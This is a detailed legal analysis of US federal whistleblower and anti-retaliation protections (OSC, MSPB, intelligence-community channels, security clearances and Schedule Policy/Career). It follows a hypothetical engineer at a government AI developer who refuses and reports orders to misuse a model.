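| Result of the disclosure claim | Individual right of action | Direct appeal |
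|---|---|---|
| Judge found retaliation | 6 | 0 |
| Agency would have acted anyway | 49 | 25 |
| No protected disclosure | 28 | 15 |
| Disclosure was not a contributing factor | 24 | 10 |
| No personnel action | 7 | 0 |
| Claim withdrawn or not decided | 4 | 7 |
| **Total** | **118** | **57** |

The second row is surprising. In the individual cases, 55 employees got as far as the agency's defense, and the agency met the supposedly demanding "clear and convincing" standard against 49 of them. In direct appeals, the agency met it every time. Some of the employees in direct appeals may still have kept their jobs, because a judge can reverse a dismissal without finding retaliation if the agency failed to justify it.

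Refusals belong to a separate group of claims, which also covers testifying for a colleague and cooperating with an inspector general. Employees won five of the 64 such claims in individual cases and none of the 35 in direct appeals. The Board does not publish separate figures for refusals, so it is unclear whether any of the five successful claims involved refusing an unlawful order.

These numbers make the system look worse than it is, because agencies have good reason to settle cases they expect to lose. Of 605 individual appeals that ended or paused in fiscal 2025, the parties settled 108, and judges decided 126 on the merits. An employee who succeeds is therefore most likely to do so through a settlement. But settlements usually bring money or a corrected record, and an agency that wanted the engineer gone might pay generously to avoid reinstatement.

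Most complaints never reach the Board. In fiscal 2025 OSC received 6,572 complaints about prohibited personnel practices of all kinds, 64 percent more than the year before. It closed 6,210 and reported 397 favorable outcomes in 295 cases, of which 219 involved retaliation for whistleblowing. Those 295 cases equal just under 5 percent of the number closed, compared with about 12 percent in fiscal 2021. Mass dismissals of probationary staff in 2025 probably explain part of the fall, since OSC concluded that those dismissals were not prohibited personnel practices.

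OSC gets nearly all of its results by negotiation. In the five years to September 2025, it filed only one petition asking the Board to correct a prohibited personnel practice, and no complaints asking the Board to discipline the managers responsible, though agencies agreed to 46 disciplinary actions in fiscal 2025. Negotiation may work well when a local manager has punished someone and headquarters would rather not defend the punishment. It is less likely to work when the agency head wanted the dismissal, because OSC needs a credible threat to sue.

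The Merit Systems Protection Board is also overloaded. It received 20,335 appeals in fiscal 2025, about four times the usual number, and its staff fell from 183 in January 2025 to 163. Even before the surge, its judges took an average of 130 days to issue a decision, according to the Board's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report*.

Asking the Board's members for review improves an employee's chances somewhat. In fiscal 2025, they granted 23 of the 73 requests they decided in individual right-of-action cases. Many successful requests only send the case back to the administrative judge, so the employee must wait for another decision.

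### The president's control over the Board

In February 2025 President Trump fired Special Counsel Hampton Dellinger and the Board's chair, Cathy Harris. The litigation that followed left Henry Kerner as the only serving Board member from April 10 to October 27, and one member is not enough to decide appeals. Administrative judges kept working, but by the end of September about 1,037 cases were waiting at the Board's headquarters.

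The Board regained a quorum on October 28, when James Woodruff took office. But it has only two members, so it cannot decide a case if either steps aside because of an earlier job. The administrative judge's decision then stands, whether or not it was correct. FedSmith's *What Federal Employees Need to Know as MSPB Recusals Undermine Review Process* (2026), written by a lawyer who represents federal employees, reports that this happened in nearly 40 percent of requests for review.

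Kerner, who used to run OSC, had recused himself more than 100 times by April 2026. Woodruff had done so about 30 times, in cases involving the Defense Department and other former employers. If the government AI developer belonged to the Defense Department, an engineer who lost the first hearing might be unable to get the Board to review the decision, but could still go to court.

The larger change came on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service did not fit the administration's priorities. A statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In *Slaughter*, the Court held, six to three, that the limit was unconstitutional. As Mayer Brown's *Supreme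 Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the majority reasoned that officials who exercise executive power are accountable to the public only if the president can remove them.

The Board's members can still argue that Congress may protect them from removal, but the argument looks weak. The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect judges of specialized bodies such as the Tax Court, and the Board also spends most of its time deciding individual cases. However, the federal appeals court in Washington had already held in December 2025 that the president could remove the Board's members even under the old precedent, and the Supreme Court has left that ruling in place. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the dissenting justices listed the Board among the agencies whose leaders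 had lost their protection.

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the statute still forbids retaliation, career judges still hold the hearings, and a president is unlikely to care who wins a dispute at a veterans' hospital. Stephen Kohn, chairman of the National Whistleblower Center, overstated the ruling's effect on such routine cases when he called it "a catastrophic blow to the rights of whistleblowers" in the group's *Supreme Court's Trump v. Slaughter Decision to Undermine Independence of Agencies* (2026). The tax-records case is different because the engineer would be accusing officials close to the president, or the president personally, of a crime.

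The Merit Systems Protection Board has also given up jurisdiction over some officials' dismissals. In March 2026 it dismissed the appeals of Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, immigration judges whom the Justice Department had fired without the usual notice. An administrative judge had ordered their reinstatement, but the Board held that the Attorney General had used a constitutional power of removal that overrides the statute. The holding covers "inferior officers," a constitutional category of officials with significant authority who rank below the president's top appointees.

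A post-training engineer is almost certainly not an officer in this sense. The person who decides which agencies may use the model, or which safeguards it must have, might be one. If the Board's reasoning survives and extends to retaliation claims, the staff with the most power to block misuse could be the easiest to fire. The Federal Circuit agreed in June to have its full bench review the case (Bloomberg Government, *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing*, 2026). Ricketts (*Quick Take*, 2026) expected the argument before the end of the year and thought the case might be the best chance to defend the career civil service in the Supreme Court.

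Employees who distrust the Board would like to go straight to an ordinary federal court. A lower court had questioned whether they still had to use the Board after the firings of 2025, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Justices Side With Trump in Immigration Judges Venue Fight*, 2026). Vladeck points out in *Bonus 230* that the Supreme Court's ruling was narrow. The justices objected that the lower court had relied on a theory neither side had raised. Justices Thomas and Barrett would have gone further and rejected the theory itself.

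Several dismissed officials have sued anyway. Liz Oyer, the Justice Department's former pardon attorney, was fired after refusing to recommend that Mel Gibson regain his gun rights. She called the Board "a dead end" and sued for reinstatement, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Former pardon atty calls MSPB 'a dead end,' sues for reinstatement*. The right-to-disobey provision might not have helped her much even before a sympathetic Board, because a recommendation is usually a matter of judgment. On December 4, 2026, Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* that a fired immigration judge's lawsuit could proceed. For now, an engineer with an ordinary retaliation claim should still expect to start at OSC.

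### The dispute over OSC's record

The Senate confirmed Charles Baldis as Special Counsel in August 2026. He had run OSC since April 2025 on behalf of its acting head, Jamieson Greer.

Baldis rejects the charge that OSC is "functionally impaired." He wrote in Government Executive's *Safeguarding the federal merit system at the Office of Special Counsel* that fiscal 2025 was one of the agency's most successful years, and he credited career staff with handling a record number of cases. He added that OSC's job is "not to interfere with administration priorities," and compared the agency to an immune system that does harm if it is too aggressive.

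*Testimony of Charles N. Baldis* (Baldis, 2026) describes a whistleblower who said that the Education Department had disobeyed a court order. The department at first found no wrongdoing, but it confirmed deliberate violations and obstruction after OSC asked for a further investigation. By then, the officials responsible had left the department. The tax-records engineer would need similar persistence from OSC.

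Critics say OSC now does less for employees and whistleblowers. *Congress must protect whistleblowers after a year of attacks*, by the watchdog group POGO, notes that under Dellinger, OSC fought the dismissal of probationary employees, but by the end of the fiscal year it was opposing those employees before the Board. POGO also says that OSC cut its target for referring whistleblowers' reports to agencies from 60 in fiscal 2024 to 20 in fiscal 2026. In PEER's *Whistleblowing Surges as Avenues for Relief Dwindle* (2025), the head of a group that supports environmental whistleblowers compared the situation to turning off smoke alarms in the name of fire safety, complaining that the people best placed to spot problems increasingly go unheard.

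Complaints to OSC rose steeply between fiscal 2024 and 2025, bringing its caseload to a record, while favorable outcomes fell from 450 to 397. A small office with that many new cases might have done no better under any leader. The totals also mostly reflect ordinary workplace disputes, so they are weak evidence of how OSC would treat a complaint against the White House.

Complaints about senior officials are a better test. On August 20, 2026, after Baldis was confirmed, CREW asked OSC in *Outstanding Complaints regarding Hatch Act Violations by Senior Political Appointees* (2026) to resolve several unanswered complaints under the Hatch Act, which restricts federal employees' political activity. An engineer can take a retaliation claim elsewhere after 120 days at OSC, but people who file Hatch Act complaints have no such option.

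### Contractor staff

Suppose a contractor's employee runs the developer's computing cluster, reports the order to switch off the logs, and loses the job on March 20. This person cannot take the case to OSC or the Board. Instead, section 4701 of Title 10 applies if the employer is a contractor to the Defense Department or NASA, and the nearly identical section 4712 of Title 41 applies to most other contractors.

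The employee has three years to complain to the inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract. If the employee files on March 23, the inspector general normally has 180 days, until September 19, to investigate and report. The agency head then has 30 days to decide whether to order the company to reinstate the employee with back pay. The burdens of proof are the same as for civil servants.

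If the agency head denies relief or has not acted by October 19, the employee can sue the company in federal district court and ask for a jury. In this respect contractor staff have a better remedy than civil servants, whose retaliation claims under the Whistleblower Protection Act are never heard by a jury. An employee with a strong case against a politically powerful agency might prefer a jury to a Board whose members the president can fire.

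The right to sue matters because inspectors general can take years to investigate. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, examined 73 retaliation investigations at the Department of Homeland Security. The inspector general took more than three years on each of 39 of them. It confirmed retaliation in 11 cases, and the department's secretary missed the 30-day deadline for a decision in all 11. By May 2026 the secretary had ordered corrective action in five and had yet to decide the other six. The figures cover whistleblowers at the department generally, so contractors may fare better or worse.

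The contractor statutes do not cover refusals to follow unlawful orders or disclosures to the press. They also provide no temporary stay of a dismissal, so a fired employee remains out of work during the investigation.

Another gap concerns dismissals that the government requests. A company may not retaliate against a worker even if a federal official asks it to, unless the request is a directive that leaves the company no choice and that the official has the authority to give. Many contracts let the government demand the removal of a particular worker from a project. An official who wanted to get rid of the cluster operator could use that power, and the company could say that it had only followed a binding instruction.

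## Reporting wrongdoing and challenging retaliation in classified work

If the engineer in the running example worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), neither the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) nor the Merit Systems Protection Board could hear the case, because the ordinary whistleblower law does not cover the main intelligence agencies. Their staff have separate rules, which protect reports to a short list of officials and let the executive branch make the final decision in nearly every dispute.

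The rules depend mainly on the employer, not on how secret the work is. An engineer with a security clearance at an AI office in the Energy Department would normally be an ordinary civil servant, protected from punishment for giving classified evidence to an inspector general or OSC. Since December 2017, the ordinary law has also protected employees who give Congress classified information, if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods.

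### Whether the president could exclude a government AI developer

The usual reason for excluding intelligence agencies is secrecy, since an ordinary retaliation case lets outsiders examine an agency's documents and question its managers. But the Merit Systems Protection Board already hears cases from people who handle secrets. In *Czarkowski v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2004), the Federal Circuit let Carol Czarkowski, who dealt with large classified contracts at a Navy special projects office, bring her claim to the Board.

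The president can exclude units whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but that description would poorly fit a developer that trained models for the whole government. If the president excluded it anyway, an engineer might struggle to get a court to overrule the decision, because the Federal Circuit described the test as a delicate judgment that Congress had left to the president.

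The president could also designate only part of the developer. A team that adapts the model to analyze intercepted foreign messages would probably qualify. If managers then moved the whole post-training group into that team, the group's engineers would lose the ordinary protections.

The designation must come before the punishment in dispute. Under *Czarkowski*, it must also be explicit and on the public record, and the agency has to prove that it exists. The president does not have to notify each employee, but the court wanted staff to be able to find out which law covered them before deciding how to report something. A classified designation would seem not to meet these requirements, but no court appears to have ruled on one. According to a House report that the court cited, the president had not designated any agency or unit as of 1998.

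An engineer might have even less protection if the president excluded their individual position under the looser "conditions of good administration" test. The main statute against retaliation in intelligence work, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* (section 3234 of Title 50), covers only six named agencies and the units the president has designated as intelligence bodies. An engineer in an individually excluded position at a civilian department would fall outside both laws, though the general ban on punishing people who complain to an inspector general would still apply.

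### The route to the intelligence committees

DeVine (2024) explains in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* that the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 created a procedure for bringing classified complaints to the House and Senate intelligence committees. Despite its name, the act does not forbid retaliation. Specific protections against reprisal came only in 2012.

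The procedure covers an "urgent concern," which can be any of these:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or executive order, or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, if it is a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about policy
- a false statement to Congress, or a willful withholding of information from it, on an important fact about an intelligence activity
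- a reprisal, or a threat of one, for reporting an urgent concern

Until December 2022, a problem of the first kind also had to involve classified information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) still gives the older definition in its public summary of the procedure. An employee who relied on the summary might wrongly think that misuse involving no classified information did not qualify.

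Suppose the engineer at the NSA receives the tax-records order on March 3 and files a complaint the next day. The engineer can file with the Defense Department's inspector general or with the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who covers all 18 intelligence organizations. The NSA's own inspector general can also accept the complaint, but must pass it to the Defense Department's inspector general within seven days.

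The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community* gives the inspector general 14 calendar days, until about March 18, to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the committees with any comments. Congress could have the complaint by March 25, whereas a report through OSC might not arrive until July.

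An agency head who has a conflict of interest can return the complaint to the inspector general, who then sends it to the Director of National Intelligence and, for a defense agency, the defense secretary. But the agency head decides whether there is a conflict, so if the NSA's director had given the tax-records order, the director would decide whether that created one.

The engineer can contact the committees directly if the inspector general does not find the complaint credible or passes on an inaccurate version. The engineer must first send the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact the committees, then obtain and follow the head's directions for doing so securely. The statute sets no deadline for giving those directions, and it bars courts from reviewing actions that the agency head or inspector general takes under the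 procedure. In the meantime, the engineer may tell the committees only that a complaint exists and its filing date.

The statute also gives the employee no direct route to the committees if the inspector general finds the complaint credible and forwards it accurately to the agency head, who then withholds it.

### The 2019 Ukraine complaint

On July 25, 2019, President Trump spoke by phone with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. In August an intelligence employee filed a complaint alleging that Trump had pressed Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, and Biden's son. Michael Atkinson, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, concluded on August 26 that the complaint was credible and an urgent concern. He reasoned that protecting elections from foreign interference was part of the intelligence agencies' work.

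Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, did not forward the complaint within seven days. The White House Counsel's Office had told him that executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications confidential, covered much of it. On September 3 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel added that the complaint was not an urgent concern. It argued that the president was not a member of the intelligence community and that his call with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

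Congress found out anyway, because a separate provision requires the inspector general to notify the committees immediately of a dispute with the director that the two cannot resolve. Atkinson did so in early September. Maguire forwarded the complaint on September 25, after the White House released its record of the call. The House impeached Trump in December, the Senate acquitted him the following February, and Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

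The government now describes the complaint as part of a conspiracy. ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) accuses Atkinson of interviewing only four people and never asking for the record of the call. It also notes that the whistleblower had no firsthand knowledge of the call and did not tell investigators about an earlier contact with Democratic committee staff.

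The criticism about the undisclosed contact is fair, since investigators had asked who else knew. The other criticisms are weaker, because an employee can reasonably believe a secondhand account and the 14-day review determines only whether a complaint appears credible.

Gabbard's office also sent the Justice Department at least one criminal referral about the complaint and Atkinson's handling of it. Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas, in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump’s 2019 impeachment*, call it rare for a whistleblower and an inspector general to be the subject of one. Gabbard did not name a crime and said she would leave that to the lawyers. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, predicted that the referral would come to nothing but would deter future whistleblowers. An employee deciding whether to report through official channels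 now has to consider that the government may seek a criminal investigation into the complaint more than six years later.

### Whether misuse of a model is an "intelligence activity"

Government lawyers could cite the 2019 opinion against the engineer's complaint. They could argue that ranking the president's critics is domestic politics and unrelated to intelligence, so an order to do it cannot be an urgent concern. On this reading, an agency's staff could report less to the intelligence committees as the agency strayed further from its mission.

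The engineer has a good reply, because the definition includes violations of law that relate to the "administration, or operation" of an intelligence activity. The NSA's staff, computers and models exist for intelligence work, and using them to rank critics is a serious violation in how the agency runs that work. Another statute requires the president to report any "illegal intelligence activity" to the same committees, so Congress evidently thought an illegal activity could still be an intelligence activity.

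Congress has also strengthened the engineer's position since 2019. It removed the requirement that a complaint to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community concern something under the director's authority, on which the Justice Department's argument partly relied. A 2022 amendment gives inspectors general "sole authority" to determine whether a complaint is an urgent concern. But the Attorney General could still issue an opinion on what "intelligence activity" means. The 2025 executive order that makes such opinions controlling seems broad enough to cover inspectors general, and the president can fire an inspector general who disagrees.

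The order to remove the model's refusals on domestic surveillance requests fits the definition more easily, because surveillance is the NSA's ordinary work. But the engineer would have difficulty showing that anyone had used the model unlawfully.

If the president had designated the developer as an intelligence unit, its lawyers would find it awkward to tell an inspector general that the unit's main product was used for something other than intelligence. They would already have told a civil service tribunal that intelligence was the unit's principal function.

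The FBI has its own whistleblower statute, which does not require an urgent concern. On October 5, 2026, lawyers for Jill Fields, a former FBI supervisory intelligence analyst, wrote to the leaders of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026) alleges that the White House and a senior Justice Department official directed the FBI in 2025 to investigate people solely for protesting against immigration enforcement in Los Angeles. Fields says that she objected internally and that reprisals then forced her out. Her lawyers emailed the letter, which they could not have done if it had contained classified evidence.

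### The complaint of April 2025

A more recent case shows what can happen when an employee needs the director's permission to reach Congress. In mid-April 2025 an intelligence employee, whose name is not public, sent the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community a one-page complaint. It alleged that officials had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed, for political reasons, to report a possible crime to the Justice Department.

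Gabbard allegedly imposed the restriction. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026), the Guardian reported that she took a paper copy of the intelligence to the White House chief of staff and told the NSA not to publish it. Nextgov/FCW could not verify this, and Gabbard denies wrongdoing.

Most of the dates come from Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the nonprofit that represents the complainant. Those for February 2 and February 24 come from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), which reproduces a letter to Gabbard from Himes and Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee:

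| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 21, 2025 | The complainant finishes submitting the complaint and its evidence |
| June 4 | The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, finds that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but cannot tell whether they are credible |
| June 6 | The complainant learns of this and asks for directions on contacting the committees |
| June 9 | After receiving new evidence, Johnson finds that the allegation about restricted distribution does not appear credible; she still cannot assess the one about the lawyers |
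| November 21 | Whistleblower Aid asks Gabbard for directions |
| February 2, 2026 | The new inspector general, Christopher Fox, makes the complaint available to senior members of Congress |
| February 11 | Whistleblower Aid threatens to sue if directions do not arrive by February 13 |
| February 24 | Two senior Democrats write that the complainant still has no directions |

The inspector general's office asked for the directions at least monthly from June. It did not tell the complainant about the June 9 finding, and the complainant's lawyers learned of it only eight months later.

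Gabbard blamed the complainant for the delay. In the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, she said the complaint contained highly sensitive information, so the inspector general had to keep it in a safe. She also said her acting general counsel had never told her the directions were outstanding. Her office argued that the law set no deadline for them, and that it had met its duty to Congress by having the complaint delivered to the "Gang of Eight," the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the intelligence committees. They had to return the complaint after reading it and could not take notes.

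Inspector General Fox's account partly supports her. He called the underlying report the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent-concern complaint. He would not have classed the complaint as an urgent concern, but he accepted his predecessor's decision to do so.

Whistleblower Aid replied that the original page contained no compartmented information, meaning secrets restricted to people with access to a particular program. It said investigators had later asked for the sensitive evidence and told the complainant how to submit it. It also argued that nobody could reasonably read the lack of a deadline as permission to wait indefinitely.

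The complainant has the stronger case on the right to contact the committees. The statute gives employees that right when the inspector general does not find a complaint credible, and the inspector general's office said that the June 9 finding did not affect that right. Delivering the complaint to eight members of Congress does not replace a meeting at which the complainant can explain it.

Enforcing the right is harder because the statute bars courts from reviewing an "action taken" by the director. The complainant's lawyers could argue that a failure to give directions is not an action, but a judge might well disagree.

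The eight members of Congress also had trouble learning what the complaint was about. In the letter published by Sen. Mark Warner's office, Warner and Himes wrote that the complaint was heavily redacted and that Gabbard's office had told them it could not provide the full intelligence report because of executive privilege. They asked whether the president had asserted the privilege, and called its use for such a report unprecedented.

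The people involved have since changed. Intelligence Community News reported in August 2026 that Jay Clayton had become Director of National Intelligence. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November (Curlee, 2026, *After Good Faith*), so they will control the committees and their subpoenas from January. The executive branch could still respond to a subpoena by claiming privilege, and litigating that claim could take years.

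If the engineer's complaint moved as slowly as this one, senior members of Congress would first see it in late December, more than nine months after the order. The engineer can at least avoid one of the arguments by writing the complaint in the least sensitive terms possible, offering the evidence separately and keeping an approved record of who asked for it.

### Going to the press

An ordinary civil servant who gives a reporter unclassified evidence of wrongdoing can be making a protected disclosure. The NSA engineer would have no protection under Section 3234 for talking to a reporter, even if nothing in the story was classified, because the section does not list the press among its permitted recipients.

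Disclosing classified information to a reporter can also be a crime. The main offenses under the Espionage Act carry up to ten years in prison per count, and courts have not let defendants argue that the disclosure benefited the public. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, to five years and three months for giving a news outlet a single classified report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems.

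The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law. This rule does not protect an employee who decides alone that a document is improperly classified and publishes it. The order lets employees challenge a classification inside the government, but they must treat the document as classified until someone with authority declassifies it.

Edward Snowden, another NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents in 2013 and said the official channels did not protect contractors. He was partly right. The 1998 Act let contractors' employees submit complaints, but as DeVine notes, Congress did not specifically protect them from reprisal until January 2018.

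### Protection from retaliation

President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19, signed in October 2012, was the first specific ban on retaliation against intelligence whistleblowers. Congress put much of it into section 3234 in 2014 and later extended the section to cover contractors' employees and threats of punishment.

Section 3234 protects a lawful disclosure to a supervisor in the employee's chain of command, the head of the agency, an inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence, or an intelligence committee or one of its members. The employee must reasonably believe that the information shows a violation of federal law or another listed kind of wrongdoing. The list includes any "mismanagement," while the law protecting ordinary civil servants covers only gross mismanagement.

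The word "lawful" limits the protection considerably. An engineer who took classified evidence straight to a committee member, without the director's instructions, would probably be told that the disclosure was unlawful. The engineer could reply that the section lists committee members as recipients and cannot be used to justify withholding information from Congress. Presidents have long claimed constitutional authority to control which secrets reach Congress, and the courts have not settled the dispute.

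The section also does not protect staff in policy-making posts outside the competitive service, so the president could weaken it by reclassifying jobs.

The larger difference from the ordinary law is in enforcement. The table compares an ordinary civil servant with a dismissed NSA employee.

| Question | Ordinary civil servant | NSA employee |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates? | OSC | The agency's inspector general |
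| Who can suspend the dismissal meanwhile? | The Merit Systems Protection Board | No outside body |
| Who decides whether to reinstate the employee? | The Board | The head of the agency |
| Who can review that decision? | A federal appeals court | A panel of three inspectors general, which can only make recommendations |

Under the directive, an agency head must "carefully consider" the inspector general's findings but can reject them. The employee can then ask the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community for an external review panel. That inspector general decides whether to convene one, chairs it, and has 180 days to complete the review. Congress wrote these panels into law in 2022 (section 3236 of Title 50) but did not make their conclusions binding.

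This may work well enough when a middle manager has punished someone and the agency head has no stake in the case. The inspector general must also report the panels' recommendations and the agencies' responses to the intelligence committees each year, which gives agencies some reason to comply. But if the agency head gave the tax-records order, the engineer would be asking that same person for reinstatement.

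### Security clearances and the courts

An agency can often get rid of an employee without dismissing them for misconduct. It can suspend the employee's security clearance, wait, revoke it, and then dismiss them for lacking a clearance the job requires. This method also works against ordinary civil servants who need clearances, so it could affect most technical staff at a government AI developer, whichever part of government the developer belonged to.

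The Supreme Court limited outside review of security clearance decisions in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a laborer at a naval base that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance, largely because of his criminal record, and dismissed him. The Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure. The Board could not decide whether Egan deserved the clearance, because predicting who might betray secrets was a judgment for the executive branch.

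Under that rule, an engineer cannot ask the Board to find that an agency revoked a clearance to punish whistleblowing. The Federal Circuit confirmed this in *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000). According to Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction*, courts have since extended *Egan* to some discrimination and wrongful-dismissal claims, and to a contractor employee's retaliation claim under a law against defrauding the government.

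The rule can apply even to staff who don't handle classified information. In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), an accounting technician and a commissary worker at the Defense Department had lost their eligibility for "sensitive" jobs that did not require access to such information. The full Federal Circuit held, over three dissents, that the Board could not review those decisions on their merits either. A government AI developer might label all its post-training jobs sensitive. It would have a reasonable security argument, since anyone who could copy a frontier model could do great damage, but the label would also let it remove staff with little outside review.

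Section 3341(j) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code forbids agencies across the executive branch to deny or revoke a security clearance in reprisal for a protected disclosure. According to the official guide *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, an employee can complain to the agency's inspector general. The employee generally has 90 days to appeal and should be able to keep a government job during the appeal "to the extent practicable." If the employee wins, the agency may have to provide back pay and up to $300,000 in compensation.

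The agency has an easier defense than in an ordinary case. It only has to show that it would more likely than not have made the same decision without the disclosure, and the reviewer must give "utmost deference" to its assessment of the threat to national security. The employee cannot sue if the appeal fails, although a court may still hear a constitutional claim, as the Supreme Court allowed for a dismissed CIA employee in *Webster v. Doe* (1988). Someone who loses a clearance for reporting a crime does not always have such a claim.

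Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that intelligence staff are learning from recent firings and clearance revocations to keep quiet. Himes said there was evidence that analysts were hesitating to write on controversial topics (The Jerusalem Post, *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*). He is a political opponent of the administration, and silence is hard to measure, but staff have a clear incentive to keep quiet because an intelligence employee who loses a clearance may be unable to work for any other agency or for most of the contractors that hire people with the same skills.

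### Refusing an order

Section 3234 and Directive 19 protect disclosures and some related activities, such as pursuing a grievance or cooperating with an inspector general. Neither protects an employee from retaliation for refusing an order, however illegal the order is. The right-to-disobey provision is part of the ordinary law, so it does not apply at the NSA.

Criminal law does apply there, so an NSA engineer would be legally required to refuse the tax-records order. But no statute specifically forbids the agency from punishing the engineer for refusing.

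The written refusal described earlier is still useful because it also discloses a violation of law to a supervisor, and Section 3234 protects that disclosure. The engineer should send the refusal on an approved system and then report the order to an inspector general before the agency has time to act, so that any punishment clearly follows two protected disclosures. The agency could still say it dismissed the engineer for disobeying rather than for reporting, and the agency head would decide whether that was true.

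## How reclassification as policy-influencing staff weakens these protections

A president can reclassify an engineer's job at a civilian AI office as policy-influencing, which puts the engineer in nearly the same position as the NSA engineer. The engineer keeps the same duties and salary but loses the protection of the right-to-disobey provision and can no longer take a retaliation claim to OSC or the Merit Systems Protection Board.

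### From Schedule F to the first transfers

President Trump created the category, as Schedule F, in an executive order of October 21, 2020. He left office three months later without moving anyone into it, and President Biden revoked the order in 2021. In 2024 OPM issued a rule that let employees appeal to the Board if the government reclassified them against their will.

On January 20, 2025, Trump revived the plan in Executive Order 14171 and renamed the category Schedule Policy/Career. No jobs moved into the category that year because OPM still had to write a rule. OPM published the rule in February 2026, and it took effect on March 9, according to the American Institute of Physics. The rule canceled the 2024 right of appeal and, as the Congressional Research Service explains, left the choice of positions to the president. Trump chose the first positions on June 3, 2026, and gave agencies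 seven days to notify the people who held them.

OPM had estimated that the change would affect about 50,000 employees, or 2 percent of the federal workforce. The June order moved about 8,000, in more than 4,800 positions. Officials said the president wanted to concentrate on the most senior policy staff. Bednar suspects that the administration started with senior managers, who fit the statute fairly well, so that if courts approve their transfer, it can later add jobs that fit badly.

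Outsiders cannot easily check these numbers because the order's appendix identifies positions by internal agency codes. Defense One (2026) called the truth of the official figures "murky." In July, Wagner (2026) reported in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* that members of Congress were having the same trouble.

By then agencies were already looking for more jobs to reclassify. NOTUS's *Trump Officials Have Told Agencies to Find More Workers to Make At-Will* quotes one employee as saying their agency had heard "we have to have more!" Another employee said OPM and the agencies were using AI to review job descriptions. A senior official called the work "an internal planning exercise" and said no new order was imminent.

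By August, the State Department was reviewing mid-career jobs at grades GS-13 and GS-14, according to Government Executive's *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*. The General Schedule (GS), the main federal pay scale, ends at GS-15.

Agencies can also expand the category by hiring into it. Partnership for Public Service's *Undermining independence and eroding transparency* found 137 job postings, as of August 12, for people who might or would start in Schedule Policy/Career. The jobs included electronics engineer, transportation security officer and some entry-level positions.

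### How one phrase removes two sets of rights

Chapter 75 of Title 5 gives most career staff advance notice of a dismissal, a chance to reply and an appeal to the Board. Section 2302 prohibits fourteen personnel practices. Congress excluded jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating" character from both protections, so an employee loses both when the president applies that description to their job.

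Chapter 43, which governs dismissals for poor performance, has no such exclusion. But it lets OPM create one by regulation, and OPM did so in the 2026 rule.

For the engineer in the running example, who has not served long enough to appeal an ordinary dismissal, section 2302 is the important loss.

Section 2302 excludes a position only if it was already in the policy category "prior to the personnel action," so the reclassification has to come before the punishment. The same is true of the exclusions for intelligence work.

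An engineer who had already reported misuse might argue that the reclassification was itself retaliation. Section 2302 still covered the job when the president moved it, and losing all protection against dismissal is arguably a significant change in working conditions. The weak point is that the president makes the final decision, and section 2302 restrains only employees, which does not include the president. A claim against the agency head would be stronger. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, the order of June 3, requires an agency head who wants more positions moved to petition OPM and explain in writing why each one belongs in the category. If the petition came a week after the engineer's report and gave little reason for including the job, OSC would have something to investigate. No tribunal appears to have considered such a claim.

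The two exclusions also differ slightly in wording. Chapter 75 excludes a job that the president has determined to be policy-influencing. Section 2302 excludes a job that is outside the competitive service "because of" its policy character, and does not mention anyone's determination. An employee could therefore argue that a judge deciding a retaliation claim must look at what the job actually involves. The government would reply that Congress meant the same jobs in both places, and that may well be right.

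### Agency rules in place of the statute

Reclassified staff have to rely on their agency's own ban on the fourteen practices, which OPM presents as preserving whistleblower protection.

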